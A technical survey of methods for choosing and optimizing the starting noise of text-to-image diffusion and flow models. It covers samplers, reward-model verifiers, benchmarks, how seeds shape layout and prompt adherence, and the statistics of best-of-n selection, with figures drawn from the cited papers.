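# Choosing and optimizing the starting noise in image generation

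## Starting noise, image generators and the models that score their output

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written prompt. Diffusion models and the closely related flow models are the dominant kind. They start with an array of random numbers, called the starting noise, and remove noise from it step by step until an image is left. Software draws each number independently from a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and an integer called the seed determines the draw. The same prompt gives different pictures with different seeds, some much better than others.

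Several methods pick, search for or compute a starting noise without changing the generator's weights. All of them need an automatic way to tell good pictures from bad ones. Most also need many runs of the generator, so the compute each run takes matters too.

### From noise to image

Early diffusion models denoised pixels directly, which was slow. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reported in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that generating 50,000 samples from one such model took about five days on a single A100 graphics processor. They instead denoised a compressed version of the image, using an autoencoder whose encoder shrinks height and width by a fixed factor and whose decoder reverses this. In a typical Stable Diffusion model at 512 pixels, the factor is 8 and the compressed array, or latent, has four channels, so it holds 4×64×64 = 16,384 numbers,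 compared with 786,432 colour values in the finished picture. The starting noise has the same shape as the latent. After denoising, a single pass through the decoder turns the latent into pixels.

To train the denoising network, developers take the latent x₀ of a real picture and mix it with Gaussian noise ε:

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

The network receives xₜ, the noise level t and the prompt, and learns to estimate ε by minimizing the squared error. As t rises, αₜ falls towards zero, so xₜ is almost pure Gaussian noise at the highest noise level. Generation can therefore start from pure noise. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors, and cross-attention layers feed those vectors into the network at every step.

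*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) describes the flow model behind Stable Diffusion 3. In training, each image x₀ is mixed with noise ε along a straight line, xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε. The network learns the velocity v in the differential equation dx = v(x, t) dt, which the sampler follows from t = 1 (noise) back to t = 0 (image). Many training lines pass through the same point, and the network learns the average of their directions, so the sampler's path bends. Flow models therefore still take a few dozen steps, whereas a perfectly straight path would need only one.

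### Deterministic and stochastic samplers

How much of the image the starting noise settles depends on the sampler, the rule that turns the network's predictions into steps. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, write one step as a sum of three terms:

xₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − αₜ₋₁ − σₜ²) · ε̂ + σₜ · z

Here ε̂ is the network's noise prediction, x̂₀ is the clean latent implied by that prediction, and z is a fresh Gaussian draw. One choice of σₜ reproduces an older sampler, DDPM, which took 1,000 steps and added fresh noise along the way. Setting σₜ = 0 removes the last term and gives the DDIM sampler, which makes the image a fixed function of the starting noise and prompt. Both samplers can use the same network without retraining. DDIM also works with far fewer steps, and it produced good samples 10 to 50 times faster than DDPM. Its images from the same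 starting noise shared high-level features whether it took few steps or many.

A more general result comes from Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*. In the limit of very small steps, a stochastic sampler solves a stochastic differential equation (SDE), i.e. one with continual random input. Every such SDE has a partner without random input, an ordinary differential equation (ODE), whose samples follow the same distribution at every noise level:

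SDE: dx = [f(x, t) − g(t)² · ∇log pₜ(x)] dt + g(t) dw

ODE: dx = [f(x, t) − ½ · g(t)² · ∇log pₜ(x)] dt

The functions f and g describe how training adds noise, and dw is the random input. The score, ∇log pₜ(x), points towards more probable arrays at that noise level, and rescaling the network's noise prediction gives an estimate of it. The equivalence holds for the population of images, not for individual paths, and is exact only with perfect scores and tiny steps. Tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, used FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). With 2,000 steps under one noise schedule, FID was 3.23 for the ODE and 3.24 for a stochastic sampler. Under another schedule the ODE did much worse, at 10.54 against 4.88.

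An ODE sampler is deterministic, so a score for the image is also a score for its starting noise, and anyone who keeps the noise can make the image again. An SDE sampler draws more noise during sampling, so the same starting noise can lead to different images. A selection method must then either score the starting noise by its average result or fix the later draws too. Software can still reproduce an image from an SDE sampler because the seed fixes all the draws.

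### What a picture costs

The usual measure of compute is the number of function evaluations (NFE), which is how many times the generator's network runs. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses 30 NFE for one image from FLUX.1-dev, a large open model, so a search budget of 1,920 NFE is enough for 64 full-length candidates. NFE leaves out the decoder, the scoring model and the backward passes that gradient methods need. It also counts a run of a small network the same as a run of a large one, so Ma and colleagues switch to estimated floating-point operations when they compare models of different sizes.

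*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced classifier-free guidance, which runs the network both with and without the prompt and pushes the prediction away from the one made without it: (1 + w)·ε̂(xₜ, prompt) − w·ε̂(xₜ), where w sets the strength. The images follow the prompt more closely but vary less, and each step requires two network evaluations.

Distillation reduces the number of steps. A one-step generator is a student network trained to produce in one pass, or very few, what its teacher produces in dozens. *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2023) uses two training signals, one from a discriminator that compares the student's output with real images and one from the teacher. SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo, which recur throughout the literature on starting noise, were trained this way. The loss in quality can be small. In the user study of *Fast High-Resolution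 Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2024), SD3-Turbo at four steps matched its 50-step teacher in image quality and was slightly worse in prompt alignment. SANA-Sprint and FLUX-schnell are newer generators of the same type. Generating a candidate in one step takes one NFE, and computing a gradient requires backpropagation through only that pass.

### Verifiers

A verifier is any model or rule that scores an image. CLIPScore uses CLIP, a pair of encoders that map images and text into a shared space, and measures how closely an image and a prompt match in that space. The LAION aesthetic predictor estimates how people would rate an image's looks and doesn't use the prompt.

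ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 are reward models, which learn from people's preferences among images for the same prompt. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, set out the standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x, c) is the score of image x for prompt c, the probability that people prefer x₁ to x₂ is

P(x₁ over x₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x₁, c) − r(x₂, c)]))

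and training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences count in this formula. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing, so a single score means little by itself, and the scores of two verifiers need not share a scale. When Ma and colleagues combined three verifiers, they averaged each image's rank under the three and ignored the raw scores.

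| Verifier | Built on | Training data | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP | 400 million image–text pairs | 57.1% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | Image features only | Human ratings of visual quality | not measured |
| ImageReward | BLIP, a vision-language model | Human ratings and rankings for prompt alignment, aesthetics and harmlessness | 65.1% |
| PickScore | CLIP (ViT-H/14) | Human preferences among images for one prompt | 61.6% |
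| HPSv2 | CLIP (ViT-H/14) | Human preferences among images for one prompt | 65.7% |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model | More than a million preference pairs | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B as judge | – | No preference data | 56.6% |

The last column gives the accuracies that Su and colleagues measured on the test pairs of ImageRewardDB, where guessing would score 50%. ImageReward has some advantage because its training data come from the same collection. Even the best model in the table fails to match the human choice on one pair in three, presumably in part because people disagree with each other.

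The bottom row stands for a different kind of verifier, a general vision-language model used as a judge. Su and colleagues give the model the image, ask "Is this a good image of:" followed by the prompt, and take the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. Ma and colleagues instead have Gemini 1.5 Flash mark each image from 0 to 100 on five aspects, including accuracy to the prompt and visual quality, and they average the marks. Without further training, such judges predict taste poorly, but they check objects and positions much better than the older reward models do. A strong enough search can find the errors that any verifier makes.

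### Benchmarks

Because of those errors, a rise in the verifier's score is weak evidence of better pictures. Researchers therefore report held-out metrics (measures the search did not use) on fixed sets of prompts.

GenEval uses an object detector to check the objects, counts, colours and positions in an image against the prompt. T2I-CompBench covers attribute binding (such as matching the right colours to a red book and a yellow vase), spatial relations, counting and complex scenes. It scores attribute binding with a question-answering version of BLIP, spatial relations with a detector called UniDet, and complex scenes with a weighted average of BLIP, UniDet and CLIPScore. Some categories are much harder than others. In tests by Ma and colleagues, FLUX.1-dev without any search scored 0.77 on colour and 0.24 on spatial relations. T2I-CompBench is not fully independent of the common verifiers,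 because ImageReward builds on BLIP, and CLIPScore is part of the complex-scene metric. GenEval's detector is less closely related to those verifiers.

DrawBench is a list of 200 prompts in 11 categories and has no automatic scorer. Ma and colleagues score the images generated from these prompts with the Gemini judge and whichever verifiers the search did not use.

### The common problem

Write G(ε, prompt) for the image that the frozen generator makes from starting noise ε. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, state the task that nearly all the methods share:

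maximize r(G(ε, prompt)) over ε, while ε stays a plausible Gaussian draw

The condition is needed because the generator was trained only on Gaussian noise. A first check on plausibility is the length of the noise vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In 16,384 dimensions, almost every Gaussian draw has a length close to √16,384 = 128, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation* (2023) shows that Stable Diffusion's images degrade as the length moves away from 128 in either direction. However, a vector can have the right length and still be implausible as noise. For example, an array of 16,384 ones has length exactly 128.

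Maximization aims at one best image per prompt. A user may prefer a varied supply of good ones, and Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, work with a target of that sort, the tilted distribution:

p∗(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(r(x))

Here p is the generator's ordinary output distribution for the prompt. An image the generator never makes has p(x) = 0, and its probability stays at zero whatever its score. Among the images it makes, one extra unit of reward multiplies the relative frequency by e, about 2.7. If r comes from a Bradley–Terry fit, exp(r(x₁) − r(x₂)) equals the odds that people prefer x₁ to x₂, so if they favour x₁ three to one, its frequency relative to x₂ triples. The tilted distribution maximizes the average reward minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Multiplying r by a constant above 1 shifts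 this trade-off towards reward.

The starting noise also has a tilted distribution, proportional to the Gaussian density of ε times exp(r(G(ε, prompt))). If a sampler could draw ε from this distribution, the frozen generator would turn the draws into images that follow p∗ exactly, because the exponential factor depends on ε only through the image it produces. In principle, then, changing the noise can reach the same target distribution as fine-tuning, which changes the generator's weights.

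### Ways of attacking it

The simplest method is best-of-n, which generates images from n independent seeds and keeps the one with the highest score. Search algorithms use the scores so far to choose which noise to try next, e.g. by making small changes to the best noise found. Neither needs a gradient, so the verifier can be anything that returns a number. The drawback is the number of function evaluations (NFE), which *Noise Hypernetworks* (Eyring et al.) puts at thousands for a single image in some gradient-free methods.

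Gradient methods compute how each entry of the noise should change to raise the score, then update the whole array. They need a differentiable verifier and enough memory to send the gradient back through the generator, which is why ReNO works with one-step generators. A few gradient methods don't use an outside verifier. *Noise-Level Diffusion Guidance* (2025) gives InitNO and CoCoNO as examples. Both define their loss on the generator's attention maps, which record how strongly each part of the image responds to each word.

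A noise refiner is a network trained once, in advance, to turn random starting noise into better starting noise. Golden Noise, NoiseRefine and Noise Hypernetworks all use this approach. Its main advantage is speed, since each new image needs only one extra pass, while optimizing the noise separately for every image can take more than ten minutes per image.

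## How the seed affects layout and prompt adherence

In Stable Diffusion and similar generators, the starting noise strongly influences where objects go, how large they are and often how many appear. The noise also affects prompt adherence because some layouts leave no room for what the prompt describes.

### What one seed does across many prompts

In *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024), researchers began generating an image with one seed and switched to another at an early, middle or late step. The switch had no visible effect, and the content followed the first seed, which had set the starting noise.

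This evidence is weaker than it seems. The test used the DDIM sampler, which normally adds no noise after the start (σₜ = 0), and in that setting changing the seed after the start has no effect. The paper doesn't give σₜ, so the test doesn't show how much the later noise draws matter in a stochastic sampler.

In the rest of the study, the researchers generated about 46 million images by running 22,512 prompts with the same 1,024 seeds in both Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL-Turbo. They then trained a classifier to identify the seed from the image alone. On new images it was right 99.99% of the time for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 99.96% for SDXL-Turbo, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The classifier may rely on traces too faint for a viewer to notice, and heat maps of the image areas it used did not clearly show what it was detecting.

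Some seeds gave greyscale pictures in Stable Diffusion 2.0 whatever the prompt, and some gave large white skies in SDXL-Turbo. Seed 0 occasionally produced a thick dark border on the left, and seed 50 sometimes added a photo frame. To study composition, the researchers combined 40 objects with 22 modifiers ("a pale bowl", "a round bowl") and measured each object's position, size and depth. For a given object, all three depended largely on the seed and changed little with the modifier.

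Image quality, measured by FID, also varied by seed. Over 10,000 prompts in Stable Diffusion 2.0, seed 469 had the best score, at 21.60, and seed 696 the worst, at 31.97. Seeds that ranked well on one set of prompts tended to rank well on a second set. Part of the gap probably reflects differences in variety, not in the quality of individual images. FID compares whole collections, so a seed that repeats one composition scores badly even if each image is fine. A mixture of random seeds scored 19.33 on another 10,000 prompts, better than the best single seed.

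The practical gain from avoiding bad seeds was small. The researchers kept the seeds that ranked in the top quarter on both FID and HPSv2, which left 65 for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 67 for SDXL-Turbo. On new prompts, drawing only from these seeds improved FID from 19.33 to 19.05 for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and from 24.86 to 24.21 for SDXL-Turbo. The HPSv2 score of SDXL-Turbo rose from 0.266 to 0.272.

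### Reliable seeds for counting and position

The choice of seed matters more when a prompt specifies a number or a position. Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, generated 512 images in Stable Diffusion 2.1 by combining 8 seeds, 8 object classes and 8 backgrounds. Each prompt asked for four objects, e.g. four apples on a snowy mountain. The researchers averaged the attention maps for the object's word for each seed and found that each seed had its own areas where objects tended to appear.

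The seed also affected accuracy on a separate set of prompts for two objects. Seed 50 tended to place the objects side by side on a diagonal with plenty of space, and 14 of 16 images were correct. Seed 23 often squeezed them into very small areas, and only 3 were correct. Li and colleagues picked these two seeds as illustrations, so the gap between them isn't typical.

They also compared five seeds on prompts asking for four objects, with 480 images per seed. The accuracies were 41.0%, 31.9%, 31.0%, 29.0% and 28.3%, and chance alone would produce differences this large about once in 8,000 tests. On object classes not in the first test, the best seed scored 38.3% and the worst 17.5%.

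To see whether layout was the reason, they generated 300 images from random seeds for each of four prompts, such as "four coins" and "two boats". Correct images had similar attention maps, which clustered separately from those of incorrect images. A four-part grid, for example, makes it easier to draw four separate objects. The clustering shows only a correlation, since any picture with four well-separated coins will have a matching attention map, whatever caused the separation.

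Li and colleagues then searched for reliable seeds among 100 candidates. They generated 60 images per seed for each number of objects from two to six, 30,000 in all, and used the vision-language model CogVLM2 to count the objects. They ranked the seeds separately for each number and for each of four spatial relations ("on top of", "under", "on the left of" and "on the right of"). For the final test, they used the top three seeds with new objects and backgrounds, and GPT-4o judged the images. They tested two generators with different architectures, Stable Diffusion and PixArt-α.

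| Accuracy (%) | SD 2.1, counting | SD 2.1, position | PixArt-α, counting | PixArt-α, position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator, random seeds | 37.5 | 17.8 | 34.3 | 22.7 |
| Original generator, reliable seeds | 43.0 | 23.4 | 40.3 | 25.6 |
| Fine-tuned on images from random seeds | 41.8 | 22.0 | 35.0 | 23.4 |
| Fine-tuned on images from reliable seeds | 48.5 | 28.6 | 41.0 | 27.5 |
| Fine-tuned, random seeds, corrected captions | 49.2 | 32.0 | 38.2 | 26.6 |
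| Fine-tuned, reliable seeds, corrected captions | 51.3 | 36.6 | 41.2 | 27.2 |

Reliable seeds raised accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points with no extra computation per image, apart from the initial search. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, nearly all of the counting gain came from prompts for three objects (43.3% to 62.5%) and four objects (29.2% to 39.2%). Accuracy for two and five objects fell slightly. With 600 counting prompts, the standard error is about 2 points, which may be why the top 10 seeds scored 37.8% while the top 50 scored 40.8%.

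Using only a few seeds makes the images less varied, so Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the generators. They produced one image per training prompt with the best seeds and trained part of the attention layers on these images. The fine-tuned generator works with ordinary random seeds. Training on images from reliable seeds gave better results than training on images from random seeds in every comparison. The advantage shrank when CogVLM2 first corrected the captions to match the images, so part of the benefit came from having fewer wrong captions. The rest may come from the better layouts. In human evaluation, counting accuracy was 52.8% for the best fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 37.8% for the original.

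### Low frequencies and layout

A Fourier transform splits an array into components that vary at different rates across the picture. Low frequencies are the slow variations, such as a left half that is slightly brighter than the right. *A Noise is Worth Diffusion Guidance* (2024) presents evidence that these low frequencies carry most of the layout.

The paper trains a noise refiner whose output gives good pictures without classifier-free guidance. The refiner changes the noise only slightly, mostly at low frequencies. To find out which changes mattered, the researchers replaced one frequency band at a time in an ordinary starting noise with the same band from the refined noise. On a scale where the highest frequency is 1, only the band from 0 to 0.1 made the refined image appear. Replacing everything below 0.03 was enough, although that region contains well under 1% of the frequency components.

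They also kept only the lowest 10–20% of the refined noise's frequencies and resampled the rest. The generator could still reconstruct the original image, and the new high frequencies seemed to affect only details. When they kept only the high frequencies, the generator could not reconstruct the image. The paper shows these results on example images, such as a corgi, and gives no success rate over a large set of prompts.

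Another test in the paper sets the noise against the prompt. The refiner received a prompt for a lion, and the generator received a different prompt for all of its denoising steps:

- With an empty prompt, the generator still produced an animal of the cat family.
- With a prompt for a tiger in the wild, it produced a tiger in the lion's layout.
- With a prompt for a laptop on a desk, it produced neither a coherent laptop nor a coherent animal.
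- With the laptop prompt and classifier-free guidance, it produced a laptop and ignored the lion layout.

A strong enough push from the prompt can therefore override the layout in the noise. The paper suggests that this partly explains why guidance improves pictures so much, because random starting noise is unlikely to suit the prompt. Without guidance, a lion prompt and ordinary noise produced scattered patches of fur and mane with no coherent animal. This is a single example, though, and refined noise contains a much clearer layout than ordinary Gaussian noise.

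### Why random noise favours some layouts

One possible explanation is a mismatch between training and generation. At the highest noise level in Stable Diffusion's training, the real picture's weight in the mixture is tiny but not zero, so a faint trace of the picture remains. Its low frequencies survive best, because averaging over a large area cancels most of the independent noise but leaves the brightness of a sky or a dark floor. The network can learn to infer brightness and coarse layout from this trace.

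Generation starts from noise with no picture under it, but some areas of every Gaussian draw are slightly higher or lower on average by chance, and the network may respond as if a picture had caused the difference. Li and colleagues cite three earlier studies that found low-frequency information, such as brightness, in the starting noise. One of them, by Guttenberg, proposed adding an offset to the noise because diffusion models did not easily produce very bright or very dark images. Video researchers call a similar mismatch between training and generation the initialization gap.

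A second explanation is that certain patches of starting noise are more likely to turn into particular concepts. Mao, Wang and Aizawa found this in 2023, according to *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop*, and could edit an image by replacing regions of its starting noise. The two explanations are compatible, since the average value of a large patch is low-frequency content. None of these studies measures how much of the difference between seeds each explanation accounts for.

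Some layout faults come from training rather than the starting noise. In *Penalizing Boundary Activation for Object Completeness in Diffusion Models*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 cut off part of the object in 45.7% of images when the prompt simply named it. Only 4% of a sample of training pictures had this fault. They trace the problem to random cropping during training. Fine-tuning on 10,000 randomly cropped pictures raised the rate, and fine-tuning on the originals lowered it. Some seeds may still avoid the fault in a particular picture.

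### Inversion stability

Most methods of choosing a noise need a verifier. *Not All Noises Are Created Equally* (Qi, Bai and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score that needs only the generator. It uses inversion, which runs a deterministic sampler backwards from a finished image to a starting noise. Each backward step should use the network's prediction at the noisier array xₜ, but xₜ is not yet known, so inversion uses the prediction at xₜ₋₁. The errors add up, so the recovered noise ε′ differs from the original ε.

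Inversion stability is the cosine similarity between the two:

s(ε) = (ε · ε′) / (‖ε‖ · ‖ε′‖)

A noise that is unchanged after generation and inversion is a fixed point and has a stability of 1. Qi and colleagues hypothesize that noises closer to a fixed point give better images, but have no theory of why. For each prompt, their selection method generates an image from each of 100 seeds, inverts the images and keeps the noise with the highest stability.

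The gains from selection were modest. On SDXL-Turbo, people preferred the image from the most stable noise over the one from the least stable noise in up to 57% of pairs. HPSv2 scored it higher in 65% of pairs on prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of real users' prompts, and in 67% on DrawBench. PickScore values barely differed between the two images. The gain over a random seed is probably smaller, because the comparison was with the least stable of 100. The method also takes a lot of compute, since it needs 100 inversions as well as 100 generations. A reward model could score the same 100 images without any inversions.

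Qi and colleagues also tried to raise the stability of a single noise, using 100 steps of gradient descent on 1 − s(ε). They treated ε′ as constant within each step, so each step turned the noise slightly towards its own inverted version. On SDXL, people preferred the optimized result to the original in 69% of pairs on Pick-a-Pic and 72.5% on DrawBench. Low frequencies may again be involved, since in *A Noise is Worth Diffusion Guidance*, noises obtained by inverting good pictures differed from the original noises mainly at low frequencies. Moving towards an inverted noise could therefore strengthen the layout, but Qi and colleagues did not test this.

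### One prompt or all prompts

*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* shows that seed rankings are stable, so some seeds are better than others on average. But its pool of good seeds gave only a small gain, which suggests that a seed's average quality plays only a minor part in how well it suits a given prompt. For example, a seed that spreads objects over a grid may help with a prompt for four coins but not with one for a portrait.

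Reliable seeds also transfer only partly between tasks. Li and colleagues reused their counting seeds for prompts with two kinds of object, choosing seeds by the total number of objects. Stable Diffusion 2.1's accuracy rose from 10.0% to 11.5%, a much smaller gain than for prompts with one kind of object.

Even within one prompt, a starting noise can suit one part and not another. In *Golden RPG*, Li (2026) gave long prompts describing several regions of an image to a network that predicts a good noise from the prompt. Over 220 prompts, average CLIPScore rose by just 0.6%, and 38% of the images got worse. Li attributes this to the network condensing the whole prompt into one vector and applying it everywhere, which helps the main subject and harms the others.

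It is unclear how far these findings apply to generators from 2025 and 2026. The seed experiments above all used generators released by the end of 2023, and even *Golden RPG* builds on SDXL. Flow models may behave differently because their training mixture is pure noise at t = 1, with no trace of a picture left. If such a trace causes the biases in Stable Diffusion, individual seeds may have less consistent effects across prompts in flow models. Different noises will still give different pictures, and some will fit the prompt better than others. A list of good seeds still has to be remade for each generator, because the same seed gives a different array when the latent has a different shape.

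## Best-of-n selection and its returns to compute

Best-of-n draws n independent starting noises, generates an image from each and returns the one that the verifier scores highest. The n runs can happen in parallel. Total compute is proportional to n, because every candidate needs a full run of the generator and a call to the verifier, but the gain grows much more slowly.

### Early selection experiments

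Karthik, Roth and colleagues (2023), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try Again*, tested best-of-n on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. For each of 1,011 prompts, they generated 10 candidates with the unmodified denoising process and kept the best one. Other researchers at the time were modifying that process to make images follow their prompts more closely. Attend-and-Excite, for example, adjusts the attention maps during generation so that chosen words of the prompt appear in the image.

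ImageReward and TIFA served as verifiers, and each was used to evaluate the images selected with the other. For TIFA, a language model writes questions and answers based on the prompt, and a second model answers the questions from the image. The score is the share of correct answers. Selection with ImageReward raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's TIFA score from 71.6% to just over 80%. Selection with TIFA raised the model's average ImageReward score from −0.22 to 0.32, while the newer Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.18 without selection. The choice of verifier mattered a lot, since selection with CLIPScore raised the TIFA score only to 72.9%.

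The first few candidates brought most of the gain. Choosing from two raised version 1.4 to the level of version 2.1, and choosing from four beat all the modified denoising methods. No seed was much better than the rest, as 10 seeds had average scores between 77.9% and 78.5% on TIFA's own prompts. The benefit therefore came from finding the right seed for each prompt, which fits the small gains from fixed pools of good seeds.

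In a user study, 68 volunteers made 5,093 choices between pairs of images. They chose the image selected by ImageReward about 2.3 times as often as the one produced by an automated version of Attend-and-Excite on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 1.8 times as often on version 2.1. The comparison somewhat favours selection, because 10 candidates took 50 seconds and Attend-and-Excite took 30. The volunteers never compared selected images with ordinary single-seed images, so the study doesn't measure the gain from selection.

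Selection still failed on some prompts that asked for written text, exact positions or exact counts. If the generator almost never gets a prompt right, ten attempts are unlikely to include a success.

### The mathematics of n seeds

If the scores of images for one prompt follow a normal distribution, the expected score of the best of n images is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The second column of the table gives this multiple, which depends only on n.

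| n | Expected best score (standard deviations above the mean) | Chance of at least one success if p = 0.1 | Same if p = 0.01 | Upper limit on divergence | Upper limit on win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 1% | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 34% | 4% | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 81% | 15% | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 2.34 | 99.9% | 47% | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 5.91 | 99.9% |

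Going from 1 image to 4 raises the expected best score by 1.03 standard deviations, while going from 16 to 64 raises it by only 0.57 and takes 48 extra images instead of three. Doubling the number of seeds always gives an even chance of finding a higher score, because the best image is equally likely to come from the old seeds or the new ones. But the best score so far is already high, so a new one usually beats it by a small margin.

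The standard deviation here is the spread among images for a single prompt. If a generator makes nearly the same picture from every seed, the spread is small and even a large n improves the result little.

Real scores may not be normally distributed. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) reports the expected best score for every n from 1 to 500, computed from 500 images for each of 200 DrawBench prompts. The curve was roughly logarithmic, so raising the score by a given amount required multiplying the number of images by about the same factor each time. The generator, Infinity-2B, is autoregressive and doesn't start from noise, but the statistics of selection are the same.

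Gains from increasing n can shrink faster when the score has an upper limit. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) tested this with FLUX.1, using a prompt for a diner with a sign reading "ECLIPSE". A vision-language model scored each image by estimating the probability that the sign was clear. The best image's average score was 0.781, 0.857, 0.885, 0.899 and 0.904 for n = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Doubling n from 1 to 2 added 0.076, but doubling it from 8 to 16 added 0.005, a much steeper decline than for normally distributed scores. These figures come from one prompt, with 20 trials at each n.

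#### Success or failure

For a prompt such as "four coins", the question is often just whether the image is right. If each seed succeeds with probability p, the chance that n seeds include at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each seed independently has probability p of producing an acceptable image, a 90% chance of getting at least one requires 4 seeds when p = 0.5, 22 when p = 0.1, and 230 when p = 0.01. For small p, the number needed is about 2.3/p.

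*Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) applies this idea to image benchmarks using pass@k, a measure borrowed from code generation. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k images passes the benchmark's automatic check. A generator that scores lower on single images can overtake another at large k if it succeeds at least occasionally on more prompts.

Best-of-n selection achieves the pass@k rate only if the verifier can identify a correct image when there is one, and it may not. Suppose one image in ten is correct, and a pass-or-fail verifier accepts all the correct images but also 10% of the wrong ones. For every 100 images, it accepts 10 correct and 9 wrong, so a random choice among the accepted images is correct 53% of the time, no matter how many seeds are tried.

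If the verifier's score and the true quality are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the expected gain in quality is ρ times the expected gain in score, with both measured in standard deviations. With ρ = 0.5, the highest-scoring of 64 images is on average 1.17 standard deviations above the mean in quality. A perfect verifier would achieve about the same gain with five images.

#### How far selection moves the output

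Best-of-n can return only images that the generator would make anyway. For a generator with a finite number of possible outputs and no tied scores, the probability of returning image x is

F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ

where F(x) is the chance that a random image scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. It follows that no image becomes more than n times as likely as before.

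Many papers gave the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the generator's ordinary distribution as exactly log n − (n − 1)/n (natural logarithms). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is only an upper bound. For example, if a generator has two equally likely outputs, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, for any n. The formula is close to exact when any given output is very unlikely to occur twice, which should be true of images from different seeds. The proof covers language models with finitely many outputs, but Beirami and colleagues cite later work by Mroueh that extends it to continuous generators such as diffusion models.

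When a verifier selects the best of n images, its pick scores higher than a fresh random image at most n/(n + 1) of the time, because the fresh image has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the best of all n + 1. By this measure, going beyond 16 seeds adds little, although the average score can keep rising.

### More candidates or more denoising steps

Before researchers turned to search, they usually used extra compute to take more denoising steps. The benefit typically levels off after a few dozen steps. Ma and colleagues attribute this to accumulated errors from the network's predictions and from taking finite steps. They proposed using the extra compute to find better starting noise instead.

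Their framework separates the verifier from the algorithm that decides which noises to try, so any verifier can work with any algorithm. The simplest algorithm is best-of-n, which they call random search. They also tested two algorithms that search around noises or partial images already found.

They first tried SiT-XL, a generator that makes 256-pixel images of ImageNet's object classes. To test whether search could work, they used the evaluation metrics themselves as verifiers. Both FID and the Inception Score, which rewards images that a classifier classifies with high confidence, kept improving as the number of candidates grew. This test is unrealistic because users normally can't access the final metric. When they instead used ordinary classifiers built on CLIP or DINO as verifiers, the Inception Score still improved well beyond what extra denoising steps could achieve, but the images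 became less varied.

Ma and colleagues also varied the NFE for each candidate. Searches with fewer NFE per candidate improved the score faster at first but ended with a lower score. Going above 50 NFE per candidate brought little improvement. They therefore searched with 50 NFE per candidate and used 250 only for the final image, which allows five times as many candidates for the same search compute as using 250 throughout.

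For FLUX.1-dev, they used 30 steps for both the candidates and the final image. On T2I-CompBench, they used 1,920 NFE, or 64 images, per output. On DrawBench, they used 2,880 NFE (96 images) to compare algorithms and 3,840 (128 images) to compare verifiers.

With 64 candidates and ImageReward as the verifier, the T2I-CompBench score rose from 0.52 to 0.63 for shape, from 0.63 to 0.74 for texture and from 0.77 to 0.83 for colour. These scores may overstate the gain, because ImageReward and the metrics for these three categories all use BLIP. The score for spatial relations, which does not use BLIP, rose from 0.24 to 0.32. This is still low, so for many prompts either no candidate had the right layout or ImageReward failed to pick one that did.

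On DrawBench, using a combination of three verifiers to select the best of 96 candidates raised the average score from 84.29 to 88.18 out of 100. The scores came from the Gemini judge, which was not used in the selection.

*SANA 1.5* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about steps and candidates for another generator. Its developers trained a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters to judge whether an image matches its prompt, then chose among the candidates by tournament. They wrote the judge's training prompts in the style of GenEval, so GenEval is not a fully independent test of the judge.

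### Small generators with search against large ones without

Selection might make up for a generator's smaller size if several of its attempts use less compute than one attempt by a larger generator. Ma and colleagues compared FLUX.1-dev without search to the much smaller PixArt-Σ with best-of-n and the combined verifier. The compute column is relative to one FLUX image.

| Generator | Compute | Gemini judge | ImageReward | CLIPScore | Aesthetic score |
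|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, no search | 1 | 84.29 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 5.79 |
| PixArt-Σ with search | about 0.06 | 84.67 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 5.94 |
| PixArt-Σ with search | about 0.09 | 85.62 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 6.03 |
| PixArt-Σ with search | about 2.59 | 86.95 | 1.15 | 0.73 | 6.20 |

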